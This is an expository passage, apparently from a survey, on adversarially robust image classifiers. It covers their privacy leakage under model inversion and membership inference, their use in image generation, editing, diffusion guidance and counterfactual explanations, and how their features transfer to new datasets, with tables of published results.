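The researchers also recommend architectures with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. Their evidence is mainly that VGG16, which lacks these connections, gave poor reconstructions on CIFAR-10 with every robust training method. On ImageNet, however, the robust VGG16 did about as well as the ResNets. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that networks with similar robustness can differ greatly in how easy they are to invert. VGG16's robust accuracy there was 48.4%, close to the ResNet-18's 50.9%, but its reconstructions were far worse.

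### Reconstructing private training data

Representation inversion starts from a particular image's representation, which an outsider would not normally have. In a model inversion attack, the attacker has the trained network and a class label, such as a person's name in a face-recognition system, and tries to reconstruct what that class looked like in the training data. If robust networks encode recognizable features, they may be easier to attack this way.

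In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) tried the attack on three CIFAR-10 networks. Starting from a plain grey image, they changed the pixels to raise the score for one class. A standard network classified the image as a bird after three steps, though it looked nothing like one. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture took 1,136 steps, and the result was a clearer picture of a single bird. The evidence was mostly visual and came from one robust network, and a recognizable bird is not necessarily a bird from the training set. When the researchers optimized the image at several resolutions, the standard networks also produced much clearer pictures, so they had seemed private partly because the simpler attack was weak.

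Robust training can also expose data by making membership inference attacks more accurate. These attacks try to determine whether a known record was in the training set, which could reveal, for example, that someone had been a patient at a particular hospital. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six robust training methods and found that all of them increased this risk. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the gain in accuracy over guessing, so an attack that is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 50%. Robust training multiplied the advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Fashion-MNIST. The likely cause is overfitting rather than recognizable features. Adversarial training makes the network's output stable around each training image, but this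 stability carries over only partly to new images, which makes the training images easier to identify.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that leakage through model inversion depends more on the kind of features a network learns than on how much information it stores about individual training images. Earlier research had mostly blamed the stored information. They trained face-recognition networks on photographs with more than 97% of the pixels deleted. An attack on one of these networks still produced faces that an independent classifier matched to the right person 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. By contrast, a network that had memorized randomly assigned labels leaked very little.

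Three existing defences against model inversion made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Torp's group could predict leakage from clean and robust accuracy with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, the fit used only 18 networks, and the adversarial perturbations were tiny. The largest allowed, 0.0025, is less than one brightness level out of 255. None of the defended networks had any robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255.

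To test whether the features cause the leakage, the researchers reversed adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \min_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y')\Big], \qquad y' \neq y$$

The added term takes a photograph of one person, perturbs it so that the network identifies someone else, and trains the network to give that wrong answer. This rewards non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The researchers randomly assigned ten ResNet-152 networks to train with or without the added term. The term cut the rate of successful reconstruction from 84% to 6.5%, which is good evidence that it reduces leakage to this attack.

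The relationship did not seem to hold for other defences and training methods. When the same researchers applied the published formula to them, the pseudo-R² fell to 0.317. Some defences seemed to protect privacy without any loss of robustness, and adversarially trained networks leaked much less than the formula predicted. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) asked whether flawed tests explained these results. They attacked networks trained in 13 ways, including nine defences and adversarial training with two budgets, using two sets of celebrity photographs and two architectures. The attack adjusts the input to a GAN trained on other people's faces until the target network assigns the generated face to the chosen person. An independent classifier then tries to identify the person from the generated face.

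They made the attack stronger by changing its loss and increasing its step size tenfold. Separately, they rescored the original reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier. The table shows results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, one of the two datasets. The percentages are rates of successful identification. The last column gives the distance from the real photographs as measured by FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. It lists the distance under the original attack, then the lowest distance across the attacks. A smaller distance means more leakage.

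| Training | Original attack | Strongest attack | Original attack, robust scorer | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 0.806, 0.712 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% | 0.758, 0.758 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.031 | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% | 0.849, 0.829 |
| NegLS, a recent defence | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 1.217, 0.796 |
| Reversed adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225, 1.225 |

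The stronger attacks show that much of the reported privacy came from weak testing. On this dataset, they raised leakage by factors of 1.16 to 6.59 in every case except reversed adversarial training. The increase was largest for NegLS, which works by disrupting the gradients that the attack uses.

It is less clear whether adversarial training itself makes faces easier to recover. The undefended network leaks most when measured with the standard scorer, but both adversarially trained networks leak far more than it does when measured with the robust scorer. The robust scorer may favour them because it relies on similar features, and Smith and colleagues treat neither scorer as the truth. The FaceNet results depend on the attack. The network trained with the smaller budget gives the closest faces under the original attack, but the undefended network does under the strongest attack. None of these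 measures uses human judgement, the obvious test of whether a face is recognizable.

Robustness predicted leakage better when the researchers combined the stronger attacks with the robust scorer. They fitted the formula to 16 networks and tested it on 32 others. On those 32, the pseudo-R² rose from 0.598 to 0.740, and the typical error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points. The formula fit the original 16 networks less closely, with the pseudo-R² falling from 0.818 to 0.672.

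Readable gradients may explain this. The GAN can only produce faces, so the attack can use only the part of the target network's gradient that changes one face into another. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients during the attack trace the eyes, nose and mouth, so the attack should be able to use more of them. However, a direct measure of how well the gradient fits the GAN's range of images predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 test networks. The gradients of NegLS also show a face clearly, but the original attack mostly failed against it.

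Results for reversed adversarial training barely changed under the stronger attacks on either dataset, but the method protects privacy by deliberately sacrificing robustness. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence could prevent reconstruction without giving up robustness.

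## Generating and editing images with a classifier

Raising a robust classifier's score for a class, as a model inversion attack does, could also produce new images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tried this without a generative model in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They adversarially trained one ResNet-50 for each dataset, with an L2 budget of 3 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and did not tune the training settings.

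Gradient steps from the same starting image always give the same result, so the method needs a random starting image, or seed, to produce variety. The researchers drew seeds from a Gaussian distribution that they fitted to the training images of the chosen class, then ran PGD to lower the loss for that class:

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

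The mean μ is the average value of each pixel, and the covariance Σ describes how pairs of pixel values vary together. They capture a class's typical colours but little of an object's shape. The procedure on ImageNet is as follows.

1. Shrink the class's training photographs by a factor of four and fit the Gaussian to them. At full size, the covariance matrix would have more than 22 billion entries.
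2. Draw a random image from the Gaussian and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Run 60 PGD steps of L2 size 1 to lower the loss for the chosen class, keeping the image within an L2 distance of 40 from the seed.

The limit of 40 is more than thirteen times the training budget, which is large enough to draw an object into the seed. The researchers published randomly chosen samples and described them as diverse and realistic.

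The classifier that produced the ImageNet samples was only 45% accurate. Accuracy measures how often the right class gets the highest of a thousand scores, so a network that confuses two similar dog breeds may still have learned a good deal about what dogs look like.

### Two scores that disagree

Researchers usually grade generated images with two automatic scores, both of which rely on Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score uses the class probabilities that the network gives to each generated image:

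$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\,]\big)$$

Here p(y|x) is the set of class probabilities for one image, p(y) is their average over all generated images, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 1 to 1,000. It involves no comparison with real images, so a generator that kept repeating one convincing picture of each class could get a perfect score.

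The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare generated images with real ones. It takes Inception's internal activations for both sets, fits a Gaussian to each, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated. A lower value is better, and repetitive images raise it because they change the covariance.

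Santurkar's group compared their samples with those of BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time.

| Dataset and score | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception Score (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| ImageNet, FID (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, Inception Score (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |

The researchers offered an explanation, which they did not test, for why the Inception Score makes their method look better than it is on ImageNet. Their samples are essentially adversarial examples, since PGD made them by pushing a classifier's prediction towards a class. Adversarial examples often affect other networks too, so the samples are likely to make Inception more confident, which raises the Inception Score. BigGAN, in contrast, learned to make images that a second network could not tell from real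 ones, which tends to lower the FID.

The classifier's ImageNet samples were also smaller, at 224 pixels square compared with 256 for BigGAN. BigGAN's Inception Score was only 166.5 at 128 pixels, so the larger images probably helped BigGAN and cannot explain the classifier's lead.

Inception Score and FID later disagreed in the same way on CIFAR-10. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, generated images with a different adversarially trained network, starting from unrelated photographs instead of Gaussian seeds. The Inception Score was 9.58, above BigGAN's 9.22, but the FID, where lower is better, was 28.41, about twice BigGAN's 14.73. A high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence of quality for images made with a classifier's gradient.

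### Editing photographs

The same search can repair a damaged photograph, a task known as inpainting. Santurkar and colleagues covered a random 60-pixel patch with the image's average colour and solved

$$\min_{x'}\; L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

where x is the damaged image and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term adds features of the class, and the second penalizes changes outside the patch. The method needs the correct label, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged image. Many repairs resembled the original. Some of the failures were plausible but different from the original, and others were obviously wrong.

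The researchers trained a robust classifier on only horses and zebras, then turned horses into zebras by editing images to raise the "zebra" score. This method doesn't need matching pairs of photographs, but it works only if the classifier relies on features of the animals. A network trained with an L∞ budget seemed to have linked "horse" with blue sky, and its edits from zebra to horse failed. The failure exposed a shortcut that would not have shown up in the network's accuracy.

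For super-resolution, which means producing a sharp image from a small one, the researchers enlarged the small image and ran PGD within a short distance of it. On Restricted ImageNet, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of pixel error) of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation. That is about 5% less squared error, but the results looked much sharper in the parts of the image that mattered to the class. The sharper detail is mostly what the classifier associates with the class, and it may not match the original scene. The researchers also turned rough sketches into realistic pictures, and painted features such as grass onto chosen regions by raising a single number in the representation.

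### Guiding other generators

A robust classifier can also steer a model that already produces realistic images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. To get an image of a particular class, researchers can add a classifier's gradient at each step:

$$s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y\,|\,x_t, t)$$

where x_t is the partly noisy image at step t and s sets the strength of the guidance. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, suspected that an ordinary classifier's gradient was partly adversarial noise, which might improve the scores by misleading Inception without improving the pictures.

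They also cited Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that logit gradients can change without affecting predictions. But guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which stays the same.

The guiding classifier has to work on noisy images, so Kawar's group trained a new one. They added noise to each training image, then attacked it with up to seven PGD steps and an L2 budget of 0.5, stopping as soon as the attack succeeded. Without this early stopping, heavy noise and a full attack together could overwhelm the network early in training. They then used the classifier to guide an existing diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels.

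| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. Almost all of the improvement in FID came from using a guide at all, and making the guide robust lowered FID by only another 0.12. The robust guide also produced more realistic but somewhat less varied images. The difference in FID may be small partly because the ordinary guide had also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients somewhat easier to interpret.

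A survey gives better evidence of an improvement. People compared 200 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same noise and class label, one with the robust guide and the other with the ordinary one. People preferred the robust guide's image in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the ordinary guide's in 32.4%, and had no preference in the rest. The ordinary guide sometimes gave better lighting, colour and focus.

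Classifier-free guidance removes the need for a classifier by combining the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the class label. Kawar and colleagues argue that a separate classifier is still more flexible because users can add new classes without retraining the generator.

Adversarial training has also proved useful for a classifier that guides image generation instead of recognizing objects. Flow matching models turn noise into images by following a learned path, and researchers can run the path backwards from real images to find intermediate points that lead to realistic results. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell those points from the ones the model reaches when it starts from noise. The classifier's gradient then moves each new image towards the path traced from real images.

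On CIFAR-10, this lowered the FID from 4.34 to as low as 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and extra corrections did not help consistently. But a score model, which is trained directly to predict how to make a noisy image more realistic, reached 3.37 with half as much computation per correction. Bojan and colleagues chose the score model for their more computationally demanding test on ImageNet. Robust classifiers are useful components, but others can work at least as well.

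### Training a classifier to generate

Researchers have also changed the training objective so that one network both classifies and generates. Their starting point is a quantity called energy, which is low for plausible images and high for implausible ones. A joint energy-based model computes it from the classifier's logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp f_y(x)$$

Logits of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, while logits of 7 and 6 give −7.31. Both pairs give the same class probabilities, so a joint model can use the difference in energy to represent how plausible the image is.

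Early joint models generated images during training by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Training was unstable and worked only on small images. Yin and colleagues replaced this sampler with PGD in a method they call Dual Adversarial Training (DAT). They begin with a robust classifier, often one that other researchers have already trained. They then take photographs of unrelated things and use PGD to lower their energy until they begin to look like the training data. The network learns to distinguish these altered photographs from real training images through the loss

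$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log\sigma(-E(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{altered}}[\log(1-\sigma(-E(x)))]$$

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. This loss lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the altered ones, while standard adversarial training continues alongside it. To generate an image, they start from a new unrelated photograph and again follow the gradient.

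The table compares the results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels with those of ordinary generators. It includes three strong recent results: UNIFIED-T from *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026), RG-XL/16 from *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026), and SiT-XL/2 trained with REPA (a 2024 technique), as listed in *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026). The other figures come from Yin's group.

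| Model | FID | Inception Score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, no generative training | 15.12 | 286.2 | 26 million |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L, no generative training | 44.46 | 27.3 | 198 million |
| DAT, ResNet-50 | 5.28 | 319.3 | 26 million |
| DAT, ConvNeXt-L | 3.29 | 310.2 | 198 million |
| ADM-G, diffusion, 2021 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 608 million |
| VAR-d16, autoregressive, 2024 | 3.30 | 274.4 | 310 million |
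| UNIFIED-T, 2026 | 2.78 | 280.1 | 62 million |
| RG-XL/16, 2026 | 1.55 | not given | 725 million |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 1.42 | 305.7 | 675 million |

DAT matches a good generator from 2024 and is far better than any earlier energy-based classifier on images of this size. But it is no longer competitive on image quality alone, because UNIFIED-T has a lower FID with less than a third of the parameters, and the best recent models have less than half of DAT's FID. DAT's advantage is that the same network also classifies photographs, with 75.8% clean accuracy and 56.4% robust accuracy under an L2 budget of 3.

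Small differences in FID mean little. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) lists PixelDiT, another recent generator, at 1.61 with its published sampling settings and 1.69 with the settings used for a common comparison. A very low FID also does not guarantee quality, since *AdvFD* (2026) found that training a generator to minimize this kind of distance can leave flaws that a fixed scoring network does not detect.

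The comparison between DAT and ordinary generators is also less direct because DAT starts from a real photograph and can keep some of its texture and layout, while most generators start from noise. Yin and colleagues could also train the network using pure noise as the starting point, but unrelated photographs gave the best images.

Without generative training, a robust classifier does not necessarily generate images well, and a more robust one is not necessarily better at it. The table in Yin's paper lists zero gradient steps for the robust ConvNeXt-L, which suggests that following its gradient only made the FID worse than leaving the starting photographs unchanged. The larger robust WRN-50-4 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the robust ResNet-50 but a much worse FID, 37.33 compared with 15.12.

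The two abilities also trade off during training. Increasing the number of PGD steps per altered photograph from 15 to 30 improved the DAT ResNet-50's FID from 6.87 to 5.28, but lowered its clean accuracy from 61.3% to 56.0%. The original robust classifier's clean accuracy was 64.9%. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) offers a possible explanation based on energy measurements. Adversarial training brings the energies of clean and adversarial images closer together, while joint energy-based training does the same for clean and generated images. The paper proposes a method that aligns the energies of all three kinds of image, and tests it on CIFAR and subsets of ImageNet.

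It is less clear how much replacing the noisy sampler helped DAT. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) treats DAT's FID of about 9 on CIFAR-10 as evidence that this sampler limited earlier models. However, SADA-JEM, which still uses the noisy sampler, had already reached 9.41, compared with 9.12 for DAT in its main setting. DAT's reliable training on large images is better evidence for the new sampler.

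In theory, DAT can learn which images are possible but not how likely they are, because under ideal conditions its objective gives the same energy to every image that could appear in the data. In practice, starting generation from many different photographs seems to provide enough variety.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision shows how an image would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. The usual way to find one is to solve

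$$\min_x\; r(x^*, x) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x, y')$$

where x* is the original image, y′ is the other class and r measures the distance between the two images. Attackers solve the same problem, and Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, quote an earlier description of adversarial examples as "counterfactuals by another name". A useful counterfactual must also change something that people can recognize, which a standard classifier's gradient seldom does.

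Generative training improves the counterfactuals that a robust classifier produces. Yin and colleagues compared DAT with RATIO, an earlier method that trains a robust classifier to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. When the classifiers were about 89% confident in the new class, the FID between the altered images and real images of that class was 25.53 for DAT and 43.18 for RATIO (lower is better). DAT reached this confidence with an L2 limit of 4 on the changes, while RATIO needed 8.

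Without a separate generator, everything in the altered image comes from the original photograph or the classifier's gradient, so an added feature, such as stripes or blue sky, must raise the classifier's score. A generative model could add realistic details that the classifier had never learned. This makes the method more useful for studying a robust classifier's features than for producing images. However, the altered images show what is enough to change a decision, which may not be what the classifier relied on in the original photograph.

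Zaher and colleagues use a robust network to help explain an ordinary classifier's decisions. They search for an image close to the original that changes the classifier's decision. They measure distance by the internal activations of a robust ResNet-50 and consider only images that a StyleGAN generator can make. They first find a smooth path from the original image to an example of the other class, then move the end of the path closer to the original while keeping the decision changed.

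With activations from a standard ResNet-50, images along such paths faded or changed class abruptly, while activations from the robust network gave smooth transitions. This comparison isolates the effect of robustness well, but the evidence is visual. On AFHQ, a set of animal portraits, the final counterfactuals had a better FID than the best alternative (8.3 versus 12.7). The gap was wider on a version of FID based on a robust network (9.1 versus 28.3), though this metric may favour a method that also relies on robust features. Another method stayed closer to the original images in L2 pixel distance.

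The search avoids non-robust features by design, which is a bigger problem because an ordinary classifier may depend on them. A counterfactual that leaves them out could make the classifier's decision look more sensible than it was.

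## Transfer of robust features to new tasks

If robustness acts as a prior on features, as Engstrom and colleagues propose, a robust network's features should be useful beyond the task it was trained on. Researchers test this with transfer learning, which uses a network trained on one dataset, usually ImageNet, as the starting point for another task. Transfer learning is common because many tasks have too few labelled images to train a good network from scratch.

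Researchers transfer a network to a new task in two main ways. With frozen features, they keep every layer except the last unchanged and train a new last layer. For a ResNet-50 and a task with ten classes, the new layer computes ten weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers in the representation, so it has about 20,000 weights to learn. In full fine-tuning, training on the new task updates every weight in the network. This takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy. Frozen features test more directly what the original training produced, since fine-tuning can overwrite features that don't suit the new task.

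Robust networks looked like poor candidates for either method, because adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy and Kornblith, Shlens and Le had found in 2019 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better features could make up for the lower accuracy. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the paper's ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 62.8%.

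### Results on twelve datasets

Salman's group trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50, both normally and adversarially with L2 perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred the networks to twelve image datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over ten runs, using the best architecture for each dataset and, for robust networks, the best budget.

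| Dataset | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
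| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With frozen features, the robust networks gained 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but less than a quarter of a point on textures, flowers and pets. Fine-tuning shrank most of the gains, but the robust networks were still significantly better on eight datasets, by three points on CIFAR-100 and less than 1.5 on the other seven. There was no significant difference on aircraft, cars, flowers and pets.

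The researchers also used ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection, which draws a box around each object, and instance segmentation, which marks each object's exact pixels. The best robust network beat the standard one on all three benchmarks, but they compared a single standard network with twelve robust networks on one detection benchmark and with three on each of the others. On COCO, the larger detection benchmark, the best robust network scored 0.07 points lower than a slightly different standard ResNet-50, the version for which the detection software's settings were designed.

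The same imbalance affects the classification table, because Salman and colleagues could choose among robust networks trained with several budgets. They picked the budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy using another. This guards against a lucky run on the new task, but not against a pretrained network that happens to suit a dataset for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The standard version of the widest network was probably an unusually poor starting point. With frozen features, this network reached 79.8% on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 89.9% after training with a budget of 0.01. In an 8-bit image, that budget is only enough to change about six of the 150,528 values by one brightness level, so it is hard to see how it could add ten points. On the two narrower versions of ResNet-50, the same budget changed accuracy by +2.5 and −0.3 points. The gains on food and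 scenes with frozen features depend on the widest network. In the other three architectures, no robust version beat its standard counterpart by more than half a point on either dataset.

The same doubtful network also weakens Salman and colleagues' conclusion that robust networks benefit more from width. With frozen features, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of robust networks trained with a budget of 3 rose steadily from 94.8% to 95.5% as the researchers widened ResNet-50 fourfold. The accuracy of standard networks rose from 79.6% to 81.3% and then fell to 79.8%, but the fall comes from the doubtful network.

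To explain why less accurate networks could transfer better, they proposed that accuracy and robustness each help, but training for one tends to reduce the other. They trained six other architectures with a budget of 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Among these equally robust networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the standard versions. Kornblith's rule therefore still holds when robustness is fixed.

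Whether robustness helps at a fixed level of accuracy seems to depend on the task. A ResNet-50 with a budget of 1 and a standard ResNet-18 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (70.4% and 69.8%). With frozen features, the robust network is 17 points better on CIFAR-10 and about 5 better on Caltech-101, but 1 to 3 points worse on flowers, pets and textures. The robust network is also deeper, which probably helps it.

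### The best budget for transfer is often very small

The best budget varies greatly between datasets. The next table compares the best of nine L2 budgets with a budget of 3, which researchers often use when they train ImageNet networks to resist attacks. It uses only Salman's results for ResNet-50 with frozen features, so it leaves out the widest network.

| Dataset | Standard | Best robust | Best budget | Robust, budget 3 |
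|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 3 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 79.43 | 3 | 79.43 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 41.83 | 1 | 39.32 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 91.07 | 1 | 87.43 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 47.28 | 0.5 | 40.34 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 0.1 | 37.10 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 0.1 | 86.49 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.51 | 0.05 | 75.42 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.95 | 0.05 | 58.90 |
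| Pets | 90.92 | 91.27 | 0.03 | 82.54 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 70.21 | 0.01 | 59.59 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 54.82 | 0.01 | 49.30 |

On seven of the twelve datasets, the best budget is 0.1 or less, at most a thirtieth of the one used for defence. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking allows even larger changes than that defence budget. Its L∞ limit is 4/255, and changing every value by that much gives an L2 size of about 6. A budget of 0.1 permits a one-level change in only about 650 of an image's 150,528 values, and a real attacker would be unlikely to stay within that limit. Training against such small changes lowers accuracy only slightly, and the ResNet-50 still reaches 74.8% on ImageNet.

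With a budget of 3, robust features are worse than standard ones on nine datasets, by up to 11 points on Birdsnap. Fine-tuning the whole network does not fully remove the loss from a large budget. On pets, the standard ResNet-50 reaches 93.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 88.1% for one trained with a budget of 5. For most of these tasks, a network trained to be a good defence is therefore a poor choice for transfer. A budget small enough to avoid harm also brings little benefit. On six of the seven datasets where the best budget is smallest, the gain is below one point, which could easily come from picking the best of nine networks.

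CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the exceptions, because the perturbation budget that works well for defence also works well for transfer. This also holds for L∞ training, where frozen ResNet-50 features did best on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

### Image resolution

Researchers enlarge CIFAR's 32-pixel images to 224 pixels before giving them to an ImageNet network. Enlarging blurs the images and spreads each original pixel over about 49 new ones. Salman and colleagues suspected that this enlargement explains the difference in the best budget. Suppose one pixel determines an image's class and differs by δ between two classes. A network trained to ignore changes up to size ε cannot separate the classes if δ is smaller than ε. Enlarging the image copies the difference into many pixels, so its L2 size grows and a robust network can detect it.

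They tested the idea by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The best budget for a frozen ResNet-50 then became 3 on nine of the twelve datasets, 1 on Birdsnap and pets, and 5 on textures. Robust networks also gained much more than before.

| Dataset, at 32 pixels | Standard | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 56.55 | 63.76 | 76.89 | 78.86 |
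| Flowers | 66.65 | 73.12 | 77.23 | 78.31 |
| Pets | 53.98 | 59.58 | 70.16 | 69.43 |
| SUN397 | 23.62 | 27.56 | 32.37 | 33.90 |

Training with a budget of 3 lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on pets by more than eight points at full resolution, but raised it by more than fifteen on blurred copies of the same photographs. Since the content was the same, the large gains on CIFAR seem to come mainly from its low resolution. Standard ImageNet networks rely partly on fine detail that blurring removes, while large-budget training makes a network depend on coarser features. Fine-tuning lets a standard network adapt to blur, which shrinks the gap on the blurred pets to less than two points.

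If coarser features are the cause, other ways of producing them should also improve transfer to CIFAR. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, blurred ImageNet photographs during training, or shrank them and enlarged them again. They then measured how well frozen features transferred to CIFAR-10 using a relative score:

$$(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}) - (\mathrm{acc}^{v}_{\text{target}} - \mathrm{acc}^{v}_{\text{source}})$$

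The terms marked v are the accuracies of an ordinary network. Both treatments raised the score while making the networks less robust, as did penalties on the size of the features or their derivatives, so a better score does not require robustness. The score can also exaggerate the benefit, because a network that loses ten points on ImageNet and gains nothing on CIFAR-10 scores ten points higher. Xu and colleagues report that simple regularization sometimes gave higher absolute accuracy than both standard and adversarial training.

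They argue that regularization, which limits the functions a network can learn, is the more fundamental cause. Their main theorem says that

$$\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{source}} \;\le\; d_{\mathcal F}(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

where ℓ is the loss on each dataset, with a final layer fitted to it. The right-hand side is the largest gap between the two datasets' losses that any set of features in the permitted class 𝓕 could produce. Removing functions from 𝓕 can only lower this limit, and adversarial training does so under some conditions. However, a lower limit on the gap does not guarantee a lower loss on the new task. A network so restricted that it learned almost nothing would have a small gap and high losses on both datasets, a trade-off that Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

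### When training images are scarce

Robust features may matter more when the new task has few labelled images. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* by fine-tuning 14,400 networks. They started from four ImageNet ResNet-50s. One was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, respectively. They froze most of each network and retrained the last few blocks on anywhere from 100 images to the full training set.

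The table shows how many percentage points the L2-trained network gained over the standard one when the researchers retrained three blocks. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. The last column compares a network trained from scratch on all the target images with the robust network fine-tuned on the same images. A positive number there means training from scratch was better.

| Target | 100 images | 800 | 3,200 | 12,800 | All | Scratch minus robust, all |
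|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.4 | +4.5 | +3.8 | +1.3 | +0.5 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.6 | +6.1 | +5.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| SVHN | +14.4 | +22.0 | +11.2 | +4.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5.7 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| KMNIST | +17.5 | +16.7 | +8.3 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| MNIST | +15.1 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

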